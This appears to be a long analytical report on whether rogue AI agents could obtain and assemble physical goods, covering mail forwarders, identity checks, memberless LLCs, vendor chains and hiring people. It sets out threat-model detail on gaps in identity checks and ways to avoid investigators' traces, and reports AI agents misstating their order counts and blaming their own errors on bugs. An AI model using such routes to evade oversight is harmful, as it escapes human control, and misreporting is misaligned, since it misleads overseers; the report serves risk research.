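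Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee doesn't dispute this. She wants researchers to record what people and machines do at every step of AI production and track how the number of people needed changes. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of people, coerced or willing, could keep hostile AIs running. Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular. If robotics advanced quickly but factories built few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role.

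The more skill a job requires, the more power the helpers would have. An AI that can guide anybody through a job can replace a person who refuses. But if it needs one of the few people who know how to fix a particular chip-making machine, that person can set the price or refuse to do the work.

A rogue AI population living inside the human economy would only have to deal directly with the people it hired for its own projects. That might be one person to install a weather sensor, or a few dozen people for a larger project. Lee's objection that people wouldn't accept being run by an AI is also weaker when the job is a single afternoon of paid work. It would matter more if the workers learned who was paying them and objected.

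### Five questions that divide the two views

For an agent that wants to receive goods and use them, the disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Do addresses require a verified person? If the firms that rent out addresses insist on proof of identity and check it properly, an agent needs a human or a company behind it before it can receive anything.
2. How far does chaining go? Chaining means having one vendor ship its product straight to another vendor, which works on it further. If an electronics firm will assemble parts that other sellers send it, the agent has less handling to arrange. Lee would expect exceptions to pile up, such as a missing screw that no vendor considers its problem.
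3. Will people serve as hands? Amodei and Krook think money is usually enough. Elkus would expect some of the people who take the money to do the job badly or not at all, and others may refuse once they know that the customer is an AI.
4. Does remote receipt survive investigation? People have used strangers and rented addresses to take delivery of goods for a long time, so there are records of how they got caught and how long it took.
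5. Can robots take over? If they can, an agent could stop relying on people who might cheat or report it. If Lee is right about the last 1%, it would still need someone to turn up.

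## Mail forwarding, virtual offices and parcel lockers, and the identity checks they make

Mail forwarders, virtual offices and parcel lockers all take in goods for people who aren't there. They differ in how long they keep a parcel, whether anyone will open it and what the customer has to prove first. An AI agent could do most of the ordering and form-filling, but the identity checks are harder because many of these firms have to record a named human before they accept anything.

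### Mail forwarding

A mail forwarder receives post and parcels for a customer and sends them on. The customer opens an account, proves who they are if the law or the firm requires it, and gets an address with a box number. To order the weather sensor's parts, an agent would give that address to every seller. Staff sign for each box, weigh it, put it on a shelf and log it in the customer's account, often with a photograph of the label.

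The customer then picks from a menu of services on the forwarder's website. Many forwarders will scan letters, open a parcel and photograph the contents, or consolidate several parcels into one so that the customer pays for a single long-distance shipment. An agent can choose these options as easily as a person can. The employee who opens the sensor's case might notice a crack in it, but wouldn't normally plug the probe into the circuit board to see whether it works.

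Storage is often free for a while and then costs money. If nobody gives instructions, the contract usually lets the forwarder dispose of the goods eventually, so an agent waiting for one late part has to track how long the others have been stored. Forwarders also refuse goods they can't ship safely or legally, such as flammable liquids, and freight too heavy for their staff. Airlines restrict lithium batteries, so a forwarder might send a sensor on without its battery.

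American forwarders that accept mail have less freedom to refuse it. The U.S. Postal Service's *508 Recipient Services*, the section of its mailing manual on receiving mail, bars them from refusing mail for a current customer or anyone who left within the past six months. It also normally requires them to keep forwarding a former customer's mail during that period. If they have no application on file for the person named on a parcel, they must return it to the post office by the next business day. An agent therefore can't invent a new name for each order and expect the parcels to arrive.

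### Virtual offices

A virtual office is a business address that a customer rents but does not work at, usually with mail handling. The typical customer is a small company that wants an address for its website and official letters without paying for desks. A receptionist accepts deliveries during office hours, then scans them, forwards them or keeps them for collection. Some plans cover only letters, and a front desk has little room for boxes, so a virtual office is a poor place to gather parts.

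A company needs an address where courts, tax offices and banks can write to it, and many virtual offices supply one that it can register officially. A virtual office therefore helps the company placing the order more than it helps with handling the goods.

### Parcel lockers and post office boxes

A parcel locker is an unattended box that holds a delivery until someone opens it with a code or an app. The buyer usually chooses a location at checkout and gets the code once the courier has put the parcel in the locker. Many buyers never open an account with the locker company, though some networks, such as DHL's Packstation in Germany, make customers register first. With most lockers, whoever enters the code can take the parcel.

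Locker companies limit parcel size and weight, and the largest compartments hold about as much as a suitcase. Couriers take oversized parcels to a shop or depot, where staff may ask for identification. Customers normally have a few days to collect a parcel before the carrier sends it back to the seller.

An American post office box is a kind of locker that customers rent for months at a time. The U.S. Postal Service offers five sizes, with doors from 3 by 5.5 inches to 22.5 by 12 inches. Customers can fill in the application online, but they have to take it to a postal counter with two current pieces of identification. If an item needs a signature and nobody claims it, the post office generally returns it after 15 days, or after five for express mail.

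The table sets the three services against the steps of a delivery. It describes typical offers, and individual firms vary.

| Step | Mail forwarder | Virtual office | Parcel locker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Supplies one for repeated use | Supplies one, often suitable for registering a company | Supplies one for a single delivery |
| Consignee | The registered customer | The registered customer or their company | The name on the order |
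| Account or legal person | The customer must bring one | The customer must bring one | The buyer's account with the seller or carrier |
| Acceptance | Staff sign for the parcel | A receptionist signs in office hours | The courier fills a compartment |
| Custody | Weeks or longer, with fees | Usually short, for small items | A few days |
| Opening and inspection | Photographs and simple checks | Scans of letters, rarely more | None |
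| Physical work | Repacking | None | None |
| Onward dispatch | Yes | Often, for a fee | None |

A parcel can wait in a locker, so the courier and the collector don't have to meet. The AI still needs somebody to lift and carry the parcel.

A forwarder does more because it takes custody of the goods and can follow instructions about where to send them next. It could gather the sensor's parts into one box and send them to a locker near an electronics hobbyist, and the agent could then text the hobbyist the locker code. Nobody needs to meet the customer, but the hobbyist has to do all the skilled work. Forwarders rarely offer assembly or repair, and a customer who wants goods counted and packed in bulk would use a fulfilment warehouse.

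### What an American mailbox customer has to prove

The US Postal Service calls a business that accepts mail for other people a commercial mail receiving agency. These include office centres, reshipping firms and shops that rent private mailboxes. In February 2025, nearly 12,000 agencies had more than 1.6 million registered customers, according to *Management of Commercial Mail Receiving Agencies* (2025), an audit by the Postal Service's Office of Inspector General.

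According to the Federal Register's *Commercial Mail Receiving Agencies Clarification* (2024), the identity checks date back to at least 1967, when the Postal Service required agency managers to sign each customer's application. In 1973 it began requiring managers to witness the customer's signature, and in 1982 it allowed a notary to do so instead.

The U.S. Postal Service tightened the checks in 1999, after criminals had used private mailboxes to receive credit cards in other people's names. Its *Delivery of Mail to a Commercial Mail Receiving Agency* (1999) records 8,107 public comments on the proposal, ten of them generally supportive. Agencies complained that their staff weren't police officers or private investigators. Some supporters wanted agencies to photocopy each customer's photo identification, but the Postal Service declined to require this at the time. Agencies must now upload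 copies of all the identity documents to a central database.

The current process for a new customer works like this:

1. The customer completes Form 1583, an application to receive mail through an agent, giving a permanent address and an address for forwarding.
2. They present two current documents, one with a photograph and one that confirms the address. A passport and a driver's licence would do.
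3. They sign the form, or confirm their signature, in front of the agency's staff. They can do this in person or over live video. Alternatively, they can acknowledge the signature before a notary commissioned in the United States, again in person or over live video.
4. The agency compares the form with the documents and must refuse the application if they don't match.
5. The agency enters the details in the database, uploads the documents and certifies every quarter that its records are current.

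The Postal Service's *Summary of Changes* to the manual, which runs to January 2026, lists no revision aimed at these agencies after the 2024 one.

A company can receive mail this way, but a person has to apply for it. The U.S. Postal Service's *Commercial Mail Receiving Agencies* (2023) states that the applicant "is always an individual", who shows their own documents and lists the company's name, address and place of registration. Even spouses who share a mailbox have to submit separate forms.

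The Postal Service's identity check is a real obstacle for an AI agent with no person to act for it, but a smaller one for an agent that can find a single willing person. The Postal Service asks who the applicant is and where they live, not whether they make the company's decisions or understand what it is doing. Someone could truthfully register as the person who collects a small company's mail and know nothing about the software placing the orders.

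The address check is also light. Under the manual, the agency treats an address as verified if the application and the identification agree, so nobody has to visit the customer's home. In 2024, a company that sells remote notary services, and so had something to gain from stricter rules, objected that the live video option lacked sufficient fraud controls. It wanted agencies to follow set steps and record each session. The Postal Service replied that it prescribes no such steps for in-person witnessing either, and that it hadn't found a need for recordings that would justify the cost.

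Registration can help investigators even when it doesn't stop anyone. The agency has to record the forwarding address and, on request, tell the Postal Service every address to which it forwards mail. An investigator who finds one of the weather sensor's parts at an agency can therefore learn who rented the mailbox and where the parts were due to go next. Postal inspectors can also order the agency to withhold a suspected customer's mail.

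### Parcels that private carriers bring

The Postal Service defines a commercial mail receiving agency as a business that accepts "U.S. Mail" for others as a service. In 2023 postal officials said they had based the definitions on the kind of service a business receives from the Postal Service, such as delivery of many customers' mail to a single point. The definition may not cover a firm that accepts parcels only from private carriers such as UPS or FedEx.

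The more natural reading of the manual is that Form 1583 doesn't apply to a business that never receives U.S. Mail. One line could suggest otherwise, because it classes any business that operates primarily to reship or redeliver goods as an agency, without mentioning U.S. Mail. But when the U.S. Postal Service introduced this category, it described firms that accept "delivery of mail" in order to reship it.

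The difference is smaller in practice, because online sellers often choose the carrier and some use the Postal Service. A forwarder that wants to accept whatever its customers order will therefore need a completed form for each customer, and customers who have completed one have identified themselves whichever carrier delivers.

The Postal Service can return a customer's mail or suspend deliveries to an agency that breaks the rules, but private couriers can still deliver parcels to the same counter. If a business handles only parcels from private couriers, any requirement to check identity would have to come from other laws, its payment company or its own policy.

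### Britain, the European Union and Japan

British and EU money-laundering laws cover address providers because criminals can use a respectable address to make an empty company look real. Britain's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 apply to firms that, as a business, provide a registered office or a business, correspondence or administrative address for a company, partnership or other legal person. The EU's Fourth Anti-Money Laundering Directive uses nearly the same words, and member states apply it through their own laws. A directly applicable EU regulation is due to govern much of this area from July 2027.

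A virtual office that falls under these rules must identify its customer and verify the identity using reliable, independent evidence. If the customer is a company, the office must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The usual starting point is a holding of around 25%. The office must monitor the relationship, keep records and report suspicions of money laundering. If it can't complete the checks, it should turn the customer away.

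These duties are stricter than Form 1583 in that a British virtual office also has to ask who controls the company, whereas an American agency needs an individual to apply. If the office has tried every means and still can't find a beneficial owner, the regulations let it treat the senior person managing the company as the owner, so it is still looking for a human. The duties are looser for private customers, because the definition covers addresses for companies and similar bodies. A forwarder that just takes in a private individual's shopping does not fall under it on that ground.

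The British and EU duties to check identity come from supplying the address, so a company that receives all its goods by private courier gets the same check as one that receives letters.

Japan more directly regulates businesses that receive mail for others. Its Act on Prevention of Transfer of Criminal Proceeds lists them alongside banks and other firms that have to verify their customers. The act covers a business that lets customers use its address to receive post and then passes the post on. Its definition of post includes freight similar in size and weight to postal items, so a small parcel from a private carrier can count. The business must check the customer's identity, ask about the purpose of the arrangement and, if the customer is a company, find out who ultimately controls it. It must keep the records for seven years.

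One method accepted in Japan for verifying customers who don't appear in person has been to send registered, non-forwardable mail to their home. The customer therefore needs an address where they can receive mail before they can rent another one. An agent looking for its first address would need to use somebody's home, so this check is harder to pass remotely than a comparison of two documents.

The identity checks for receiving the weather sensor's parts depend on the country. In the United States, a private individual who had the parts sent to a forwarder would complete Form 1583 if any of them might come by post. In Japan they would also have to prove their identity, but in Britain they could fall outside the rules for address providers. If a company placed the order, a British virtual office would check the company more closely than an American mailbox shop would.

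### Someone has to be the customer

All of these rules assume that the other party to the contract is a person or company. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract by clicking "I agree", even if no human looked at the terms. But the contract binds the people or companies that use the software, so there is no one to bind when nobody is using the agent.

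Most deliveries would go through even though the agent isn't a legal person, because a seller who has been paid for a circuit board will post it. The agent's legal status matters when something goes wrong. If the forwarder kept the sensor's parts and the money, for example, the agent could leave a bad review, but it couldn't demand a refund in court or make an insurance claim.

An agent could get round this by working through a company, which would own the parts and owe the storage fees. A company normally has human owners or managers, who would answer for it, but Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that an American company doesn't need any.

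### A company with nobody in it

Bayern's argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form whose owners are called members. State laws leave LLCs unusually free to set their own internal rules in an operating agreement. A founder could create an LLC, write an agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides, and then leave. If the company continued to exist after the founder left, it would have no members, and software would control a legal person.

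In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) connected this idea to digital money. Bitcoin already allowed software to hold funds and do business without an account tied to a person, and he suggested the memberless company as a corresponding legal structure. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern (2019) says he thinks software can buy a house or file a lawsuit through an LLC, and that this amounts to legal personhood or something very close to it. He concedes that almost any lawyer would say software can't do these things.

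Bayern (2021), in *In the Company of Robots*, notes that the technique works regardless of the software's "intelligence", so a simple set of rules would do as well as an advanced AI. But an existing person or company has to set it up. A rogue agent would have to persuade someone to found the LLC or find a company that would.

One objection is that under many state laws, an LLC dissolves if it has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. It is unclear whether an operating agreement can override that rule. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern argues that organisers have so many legal routes and jurisdictions available that regulators would find such companies very hard to prevent, though he grants that everything in law is open to dispute.

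Other critics expect judges to find a way to stop it whatever the statutes allow. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, lists three of their reasons: the result is too far outside legal experience, courts will fear that robots could take over the world, and the purpose of law is to promote human rights. He rejects these as predictions about what courts will do. His argument is careful, but it is about the wording of the statutes. A judge faced with an unpaid bill and an empty company would also have practical reasons to look for the people who set it up.

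The dispute has limited bearing on receiving parcels. Even if Bayern is right that the memberless LLC can own a weather sensor, it can't complete Form 1583, because the applicant has to be an individual with two identity documents. A British virtual office would ask who controls the company and get an answer that fits none of its usual categories. A British company couldn't copy the design exactly, because British law requires at least one human director.

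The memberless company could still hire an employee or contractor to apply for the mailbox and put their own name on the form. The LLC would have a legal right to the goods, which an AI agent acting without a company lacks. Bayern's structure would therefore help an agent keep what it bought once it had found a person to receive the goods.

### How well the checks work

In its 2025 audit, the USPS Office of Inspector General found large gaps in the records. It checked a random sample of 205 agencies for Form 1583-A, which an agency must file before it can accept mail for others. Fourteen had none on file. Of the 191 forms on file, 133 were outdated versions, 94 lacked proper identification details and 75 were missing information such as a name, home address or signature.

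These figures describe the people who run the agencies. The auditors didn't test whether customers' own forms were genuine, so the 94 bad records, or 49%, don't measure the chance that an unidentified customer could rent a mailbox. An outdated form may also be harmless. But the Postal Service relies on agencies to check their customers, and in about half the sample it couldn't show that it had properly checked the agency.

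The auditors also asked about mail sampling. Postal staff are supposed to check a sample of an agency's mail occasionally to confirm that each addressee has an approved form. Letter carriers can't check this on delivery because they have no access to the forms, as the Postal Service explained in 2023. Of the 24 managers and supervisors interviewed, 21 said they weren't doing the sampling. The other three said they were but had no documents to show it, since no postal system required any. The auditors chose the 24 by judgment, so the proportion may not hold nationally.

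Even full compliance would involve little scrutiny. The auditors estimated that a local post office should spend three hours and 40 minutes a year overseeing each agency, including four mail samples of 20 minutes each. The average agency has roughly 135 customers, so a sample might well miss one who gets a few small boxes a year.

Postal managers disputed much of this. They said the auditors had misrepresented or left out some policies and hadn't properly considered improvements already under way, including the customer database, which held only 39% of the records by February 2025. In the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Audit Resolution Letter* (2026), the auditors accepted the Postal Service's planned actions on communication and internal controls and closed those recommendations. That settles the disagreement about what to do, but the letter contains no new measurement of compliance.

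The written rules require a verified person to rent an address, and they would stop an agent that followed them honestly and had no human help. The evidence on enforcement, including the audit, is too weak to show whether they would reliably stop anyone else. An agent could also avoid the agencies by paying someone to accept parcels at home. People who use reshipping mules or have goods sent to vacant houses already do without a rented address.

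Inspectors could get better evidence by submitting a mixture of valid and deliberately faulty applications to agencies, in person and over video, and publishing how many of each kind the staff rejected. Both numbers would matter, because an agency that rejects many valid applications isn't checking identity well either. The video applications should include some with synthetic faces and voices.

If one person rented mailboxes at 40 agencies for 40 small companies, the Postal Service could in principle see the pattern in the central database, while each agency would see only one customer with good documents. Figures on how often staff search for such patterns, and what they do when they find one, would show whether registration limits large operations as well as recording them. So would the number of past investigations in which the name on Form 1583 led to the person actually using the mailbox,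 and the number of days that took.

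## Whether goods can pass between vendors without the buyer touching them

If an agent sends the weather sensor's parts to a mail forwarder, they end up in a box on a shelf. The agent could instead have the sellers ship them straight to a firm that solders them together. Businesses routinely have one vendor ship to another like this, often because they have no warehouse or factory of their own.

Printful, a company that prints designs on clothes and other goods, can add a customer's own thank-you cards or packaging to each order. According to Printful's *Do I have to ship my branding materials to you personally*, a third-party manufacturer can send these straight to Printful's warehouse, so the customer never needs to handle them. The customer has to register the shipment online, the manufacturer has to follow the packing and labelling rules, and one of them has to pay any import duties in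 advance.

### Drop shipping and fulfilment warehouses

In drop shipping, a shop takes an order and has its supplier send the goods directly to the customer. The supplier needs little more than payment and a correct address. Under its *Blind Shipment Policy*, for example, the electronic parts distributor OnlineComponents.com ships to whatever address the buyer enters, leaves prices off the packing list and emails the invoice to the buyer.

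Marketplaces add conditions. Amazon requires the seller's name to be the only one on the packaging and invoices, according to *Drop Shipping on Amazon*, a forum post by Bryce_Amazon, a member of its staff. Sellers can't buy an item from another shop and have that shop send it to their customer, and they risk suspension if they do. They also have to handle returns, so even a business that never touches its goods needs somewhere for returns to go.

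A third-party fulfilment firm receives, stores, packs and ships goods for a seller, and the goods can come straight from the factory. The seller has to tell the firm exactly what is in each box before it arrives. DP World's *On-Hold Receiving & Resolution Timelines* requires a receiving order that lists every item and its quantity. Staff put a box on hold if it arrives without a receiving order, has the wrong barcode or contains more than the order lists. The seller then has a day or two to fix the problem before daily charges begin, at €25 for a missing receiving order and €10 for most other faults. Spaceship, another fulfilment firm, disposes of shipments that it still can't identify after 15 days.

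Amazon is similarly strict about what its warehouses accept. *FBA prep, packaging, and labeling* specifies barcodes, label sizes and secure packaging, and rules out products that need multi-piece assembly, such as a wheelbarrow with loose handles. Amazon may refuse, return or repackage goods that break the rules, at the seller's expense. *Shipping and routing requirements* adds that Amazon may also dispose of them or block the seller's future shipments.

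This paperwork suits an AI agent, which can fill in forms and match part numbers. But someone at the factory still has to put the right label on each box, and the agent can't see them do it.

Fulfilment firms will do some work on the goods, but even simple tasks can count as extra. According to a guide from Faire, a wholesale marketplace, staff at the fulfilment firm ShipBob will inspect a product, add a barcode or put together items that arrived separately, but each job needs its own work order and has its own fees. Folding a custom box counts as extra work if it takes more than eight folds. ShipBob also lists assembly, serial-number scans, fragile products and laptop batteries as outside its standard service.

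A chain of vendors may stop working if one of them drops a service. Printful used to store products made by other firms but no longer does so anywhere. According to Feedvisor, which sells services to Amazon sellers, Amazon ended its paid service for preparing sellers' goods in January 2026. Sellers who relied on it had to add another firm to the chain or get their factory to do the work.

### Print-on-demand

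A print-on-demand company makes each item after somebody orders it. It stocks the blank shirts, so the customer sends only a design and the buyer's address. Printful's *Why is my order on hold?* lists what can stop an order: a problem with the print file, an incomplete address, missing stock, or a security or payment concern. The customer can usually fix the order online. If nobody fixes it within 30 days, Printful cancels and refunds it.

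If a shirt arrives damaged or misprinted, Printful sends a replacement or refunds the money, and the buyer doesn't have to return the first one. Printful asks for a clear photograph of the fault. It doesn't give a refund when the customer ordered the wrong size.

Printers check whether they can do the job, not whether the customer will like the result. In *Issues with artwork*, Gelato instructs the printers who fulfil its orders to print blurry designs and white artwork on white backgrounds as they are. They should stop and report a problem only if the file is blank, has a layout fault or contains something they object to. An agent that chose white lettering for a white shirt could therefore receive a correctly printed shirt that looks plain.

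### Electronics assembly with the customer's own parts

An electronics assembler uses machines to place components on a circuit board and solder them. Assemblers often buy the components themselves, but many also accept parts that the customer has had sent in, which they call consigned parts. JLCPCB, a Chinese manufacturer, sets out the process for parts from abroad in JLCPCB's *Overseas Component Consignment User Guide*, last updated in July 2026:

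1. The customer registers the shipment online, giving the price, manufacturer, use, country of origin, weight and customs code of each part, with purchase records to support the price.
2. JLCPCB compares the price with the market within two working days and asks the customer to correct it if it looks wrong.
3. The customer pays a refundable deposit for import duty and value-added tax, plus a handling fee of 2% with a minimum of $10.
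4. The parts travel to a warehouse in Hong Kong, where staff compare them with the form. If the quantities differ, the customer has to confirm the corrected figures.
5. JLCPCB stores the parts free for up to three years, and the customer uses them by ordering assembled boards.

On $200 of parts with no import duty, the deposit would be $26 (13% tax) and the fee $10. JLCPCB handles the Chinese customs declaration, so the customer doesn't need a broker. The customer must be a legal person, however, because they formally sell the parts to JLCPCB, which may only sell them back to the same customer. The parts must not leave until JLCPCB has approved the shipment, so a distributor that usually ships the same day would have to wait.

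Other assemblers have their own rules. In *Consigned Parts*, CircuitHub asks for at least 40 of each part and 5–10% extra, with surface-mounted parts in the continuous tape that feeds its machines. It won't accept a complete kit of parts. Under its *Kitting guidelines*, Sierra Assembly charges $7 for each type of part and requires a quote or order number on the parcel. According to *How do I Consign Materials and How do I Select my Inventory*, MacroFab lets the customer send new parts or go ahead anyway when parts don't meet the requirements. If too few arrive, it fits the ones it has.

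Consigned parts often cause trouble. Altium's *Worthington Assembly Reveals What It Takes To Buy Parts* quotes an assembler who calls them one of the firm's biggest hassles because they tend to arrive late or in insufficient quantities. PCBasic has seen counterfeit, used, corroded and damp parts, and NextPCB warns that it can't verify parts from marketplaces such as eBay. None of these firms gives a failure rate, and those that would rather buy the parts themselves have a reason to emphasize the problems.

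An agent can avoid these problems most simply by letting the assembler buy the parts. MacroFab's *Inventory Management Solutions that Deliver* advertises a service that runs from buying components to final distribution. A buyer who uses it has fewer vendors to coordinate.

### The weather sensor in five hand-offs

In this example, an agent buys 40 weather sensors because some assemblers won't handle fewer. The table shows the circuit board's path from the parts distributor to the roof.

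| Hand-off | What the receiver does | Standard or custom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parts distributor to electronics assembler | Solders the chips and the probe's socket to the board | Standard, if the parts and paperwork meet the assembler's rules |
| 2. Assembler to workshop | Fits the board, probe and battery into the case and attaches the bracket | Custom |
| 3. Workshop to fulfilment warehouse | Stores the boxed sensors until the agent orders one out | Standard, with possible extra rules for the battery |
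| 4. Warehouse to installer | Accepts the parcel | Standard |
| 5. Installer to building owner | The installer mounts the sensor and leaves it in the owner's custody | Custom, and on site |

No standard service covers the workshop stage, so the agent has to find a workshop, send drawings, agree a price and explain which way round the probe goes. Some assemblers will also put boards into cases, but they quote for each job separately. Once the sensors are in labelled boxes, the warehouse can treat them like any other product. Installing them on the roof is custom work again.

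Ordering 40 sensors makes the workshop's job more routine, because a worker who has learned to assemble one can assemble the other 39 from the same instructions. The installers benefit less, because the houses have different roofs and their owners are home at different times.

A vendor may not handle every small item the job needs. Under JLCPCB's *Consignment Parts Terms & Conditions*, the company doesn't process batteries, and returns or discards any it receives. It also can't ship loose screws and nuts with the finished boards, for customs reasons. Lee's argument about leftover tasks implies that gaps like these will occur, but these ones are easy to fill. Another seller can post screws to the workshop, and the installer can buy ordinary batteries nearby.

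Five hand-offs is also an undercount. The probe, case, bracket and battery each reach the workshop from their own sellers, which makes nine.

### Why inspection matters more than transport

The following figures are illustrative, because no one has published success rates for chains like this. Five independent hand-offs that each succeed with probability p all succeed with probability p⁵. Now suppose that the agent notices a share d of the failures and retries each of those once. The chance that a hand-off succeeds on either the first or the second attempt is

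s = p + (1 − p) × d × p

and the whole chain succeeds with probability s⁵.

| Success at each hand-off (p) | Share of failures noticed and retried (d) | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 59% |
| 95% | None | 77% |
| 99% | None | 95% |
| 95% | Half | 88% |
| 95% | All | 99% |
| 90% | All | 95% |

If each hand-off succeeds 95% of the time, noticing every failure raises the whole chain's chance of success from 77% to 99%. Without inspection, the vendors would have to cut their failures from one in 20 to one in 400 to get the same result. A chain with less reliable vendors can succeed more often if the agent notices more of their failures. When vendors fail 10% of the time and the agent notices every failure, the chain succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 88% when vendors fail 5% of the time and the agent notices only half of the failures.

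Firms already move parcels well. In *Exhibit A* of a contract for fulfilment services, Faire promises to ship 99% of standard orders on time. This is a contractual target, not a measured result, and it excludes badly labelled goods and orders for which the seller supplied inaccurate information. An agent working from a distance is especially likely to make those mistakes.

The calculation overstates the benefit of retries because it assumes that the agent finds each fault immediately. Faults found later can take more work to fix, so a simple early check can be more useful than a thorough one at the end. For example, if the assembler discovers that the sockets are wrong, the agent can order new ones, but if the installer discovers it on the roof, the workshop has already sealed the boards in their cases and most of the chain has to start again.

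The hand-offs also aren't independent when they all rely on the agent's instructions. If the agent orders the wrong socket, the distributor ships it, the assembler checks the part number against the agent's list, and the warehouse counts 40 boxes. Each firm does its job correctly, but none of the sensors works. In the extreme case, the hand-offs either all succeed or all fail, depending on whether the agent made a mistake, so a 5% chance of a mistake gives the chain a 95% chance of success. That is better than the 77% for independent hand-offs, but retrying no longer helps because the agent sends the same wrong instructions again.

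Shared faults do the most damage in large orders. If all 40 probes come from one bad batch, the agent loses every one, whereas separate faults might have ruined only two.

### Looking at goods from a distance

Photographs are the cheapest form of inspection. Cofactr, an American firm that buys electronic parts for manufacturers, can combine parts from many suppliers into a single kit and send it to the assembler. According to Cofactr's *Ship As a Kit and/or Drop Shipping*, its staff count and label the parts, photograph every incoming item, and record batch codes, countries of origin and certificates. Customers can save time by having parts skip the warehouse, but those parts don't get these checks. Using the warehouse adds a hand-off. If each hand-off succeeds 95% of the time, the extra one would lower the chance that they all succeed from 77% to 74%. The added risk would be worth accepting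 if the warehouse caught even a modest share of the shortages.

A photograph can show a cracked case or an empty bag, but not whether a chip works, whether there is a fault on a side nobody photographed, or whether the item is a good counterfeit.

Electrical tests find faults that a camera misses, but the agent has to request the tests. JLCPCB doesn't test consigned parts before or after assembly, and accepts no responsibility for boards that fail because of them. An agent could write a test procedure and pay the assembler to run it on each board. The report would cover only the faults that the agent thought of, and would usually come from the firm whose work was being tested. A certificate from the original manufacturer doesn't prove that the parts are genuine, because someone can put real papers in a box of fake parts.

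The agent can pay an independent inspector to visit the workshop. Inspection companies routinely do this for importers, and their staff can handle and test the product. They usually check only a sample, and if 2% of a large batch is faulty, an inspector who tests 20 units has about a one-in-three chance of finding a bad one (1 − 0.98²⁰). The inspector also works from the customer's checklist, so the visit may not reveal a misunderstanding in the agent's design. An afternoon's inspection may cost more than a small batch of sensors is worth.

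Some products can test themselves. The weather sensor already has a mobile connection, so whenever somebody switches it on, it could measure its battery voltage, check that the probe responds and send the results to the agent. If the workshop powered up each sensor before boxing it, the results would reveal a dead probe while the workshop could still repair it. Missing results are harder to interpret, because the sensor could be broken, out of range or still in its box. Self-tests also can't detect every fault, such as a badly sealed case that doesn't cause problems until it rains.

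Design can prevent some mistakes. If a plug fits only one way round, the agent doesn't have to check its orientation in a photograph. Designing such features takes effort, which is easier to justify for a thousand sensors than for one.

Inspection creates records, and Cofactr keeps its records of batch codes and certificates forever. These help a customer trace a bad batch of probes, but they could also help an investigator trace the customer. A rogue AI population that wanted to avoid attention would therefore have a reason to inspect less.

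### Shops run by AI agents

AI agents have already sold goods that other companies made and shipped. In the summer of 2025, the website AI Digest ran a contest in its AI Village, an experiment that gives several AI agents their own computers and a common goal. Four agents had about three weeks to open merchandise stores and make as much profit as possible. They mostly used Printful, which printed and shipped the orders.

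AI Digest's *Holiday* reports results from the agents' Printful accounts, which an organiser checked afterwards. Claude Opus 4 made $126 profit on 24 orders, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made $68 on eight, OpenAI's o3 made $39 on eight, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made $22 on four. Together they made $255 profit on 44 orders worth $979. At least one buyer was a viewer who talked to the agents in the project's chat, so the sales are weak evidence of whether the shops could have attracted ordinary customers.

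The agents never had to touch a shirt, and sales continued even when they had lost track of their orders. Opus thought it had many more orders than it did, and o3 thought it had none. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary written by another AI model, lists 40 orders for Opus and zero for o3, but the organiser's check of the accounts contradicts both figures.

The agents had more difficulty with websites than with goods. Opus spent over an hour on a button that didn't work because the name of Opus's store was too long. A viewer eventually pointed this out. In *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its troubles on software bugs. The human editor added that most of these were Gemini's own mistakes, and that it had ignored a reply from the helpdesk it emailed. The agents weren't fully independent, since they could use an organiser's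 details for steps that required a human's identity.

After the contest, viewers told the agents that most of their T-shirts came in only one size. One person had bought an extra-small shirt they couldn't wear because it was the only size available. The agents hadn't realised that they had to click on each size separately in Printful. Opus tried to fix one of its shirts and ended up offering it only in 5XL.

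An extra-small shirt can be printed, packed and posted without a fault. Printful's refund policy doesn't cover a wrong size either, so its quality system had nothing to correct. The agents found out about the error because a customer tried the shirt on. The independence assumption leaves out this kind of shared error, and Opus's first attempt at a repair shows why a retry may not remove it.

All four models date from the first half of 2025. Agents have since become much better at using software, so the models' misclicks are weak evidence about what agents can do now. Clothius, a merchandise agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), made a decent profit on many of its custom products a few months later, though people still approved purchases and delivered the goods.

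These shops show that an agent can sell through a standard chain, with some human help. They are much weaker evidence for custom chains, because Printful had already connected the steps. It stocked the blanks, knew how to print on them and had a procedure for lost parcels. For its Quick Stores, Printful also handles buyers' complaints. An agent making weather sensors would have to arrange all of this between firms that have never worked together.

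### Testing a custom chain

A convincing trial would give an agent a budget and a design for something harmless, such as the weather sensor, and limit it to messages and payments. The product should pass through at least five unconnected vendors, two of them doing custom work. The researchers would provide the legal person and the accounts, then stay out of the way and record every time somebody had to rescue the project. Workers at the vendors would count as part of the chain, but if a researcher told the agent why a button wasn't working, that would count as a rescue.

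The researchers should also plant faults, such as a short count, a cracked case and a plug that doesn't fit. They could then replace the invented values of d in the table with the share of faults the agent noticed and how many hand-offs it took to notice them. Some faults should be in the original design, because vendors who check goods against the agent's paperwork are unlikely to catch those. Comparing the agent with a human buyer working under the same restrictions would show how many failures came from distance and how many from the agent.

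One finished sensor would show that a custom chain can work, but not how often. Researchers would need 59 successful runs without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 5%, because a chain that failed 5% of the time would still complete 59 runs in a row slightly less than one time in 20. The runs would also have to use different products and vendors, because 59 runs of the same order would mostly test whether those vendors could repeat it.

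## Whether people will act as the hands of an AI agent

Vendors will pass a weather sensor's parts from one to the next, but fitting the board into its case and mounting the sensor on a roof are custom jobs, so the agent has to hire somebody. Krook argued that an agent with a login and payment details can already hire people. The best evidence comes from RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can advertise jobs to people, and from shops where the startup Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of human workers.

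### A marketplace for hiring people

In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a site where people list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can hire one of them directly or post a task and wait for applications. The site can hold the customer's money in escrow until the worker has finished.

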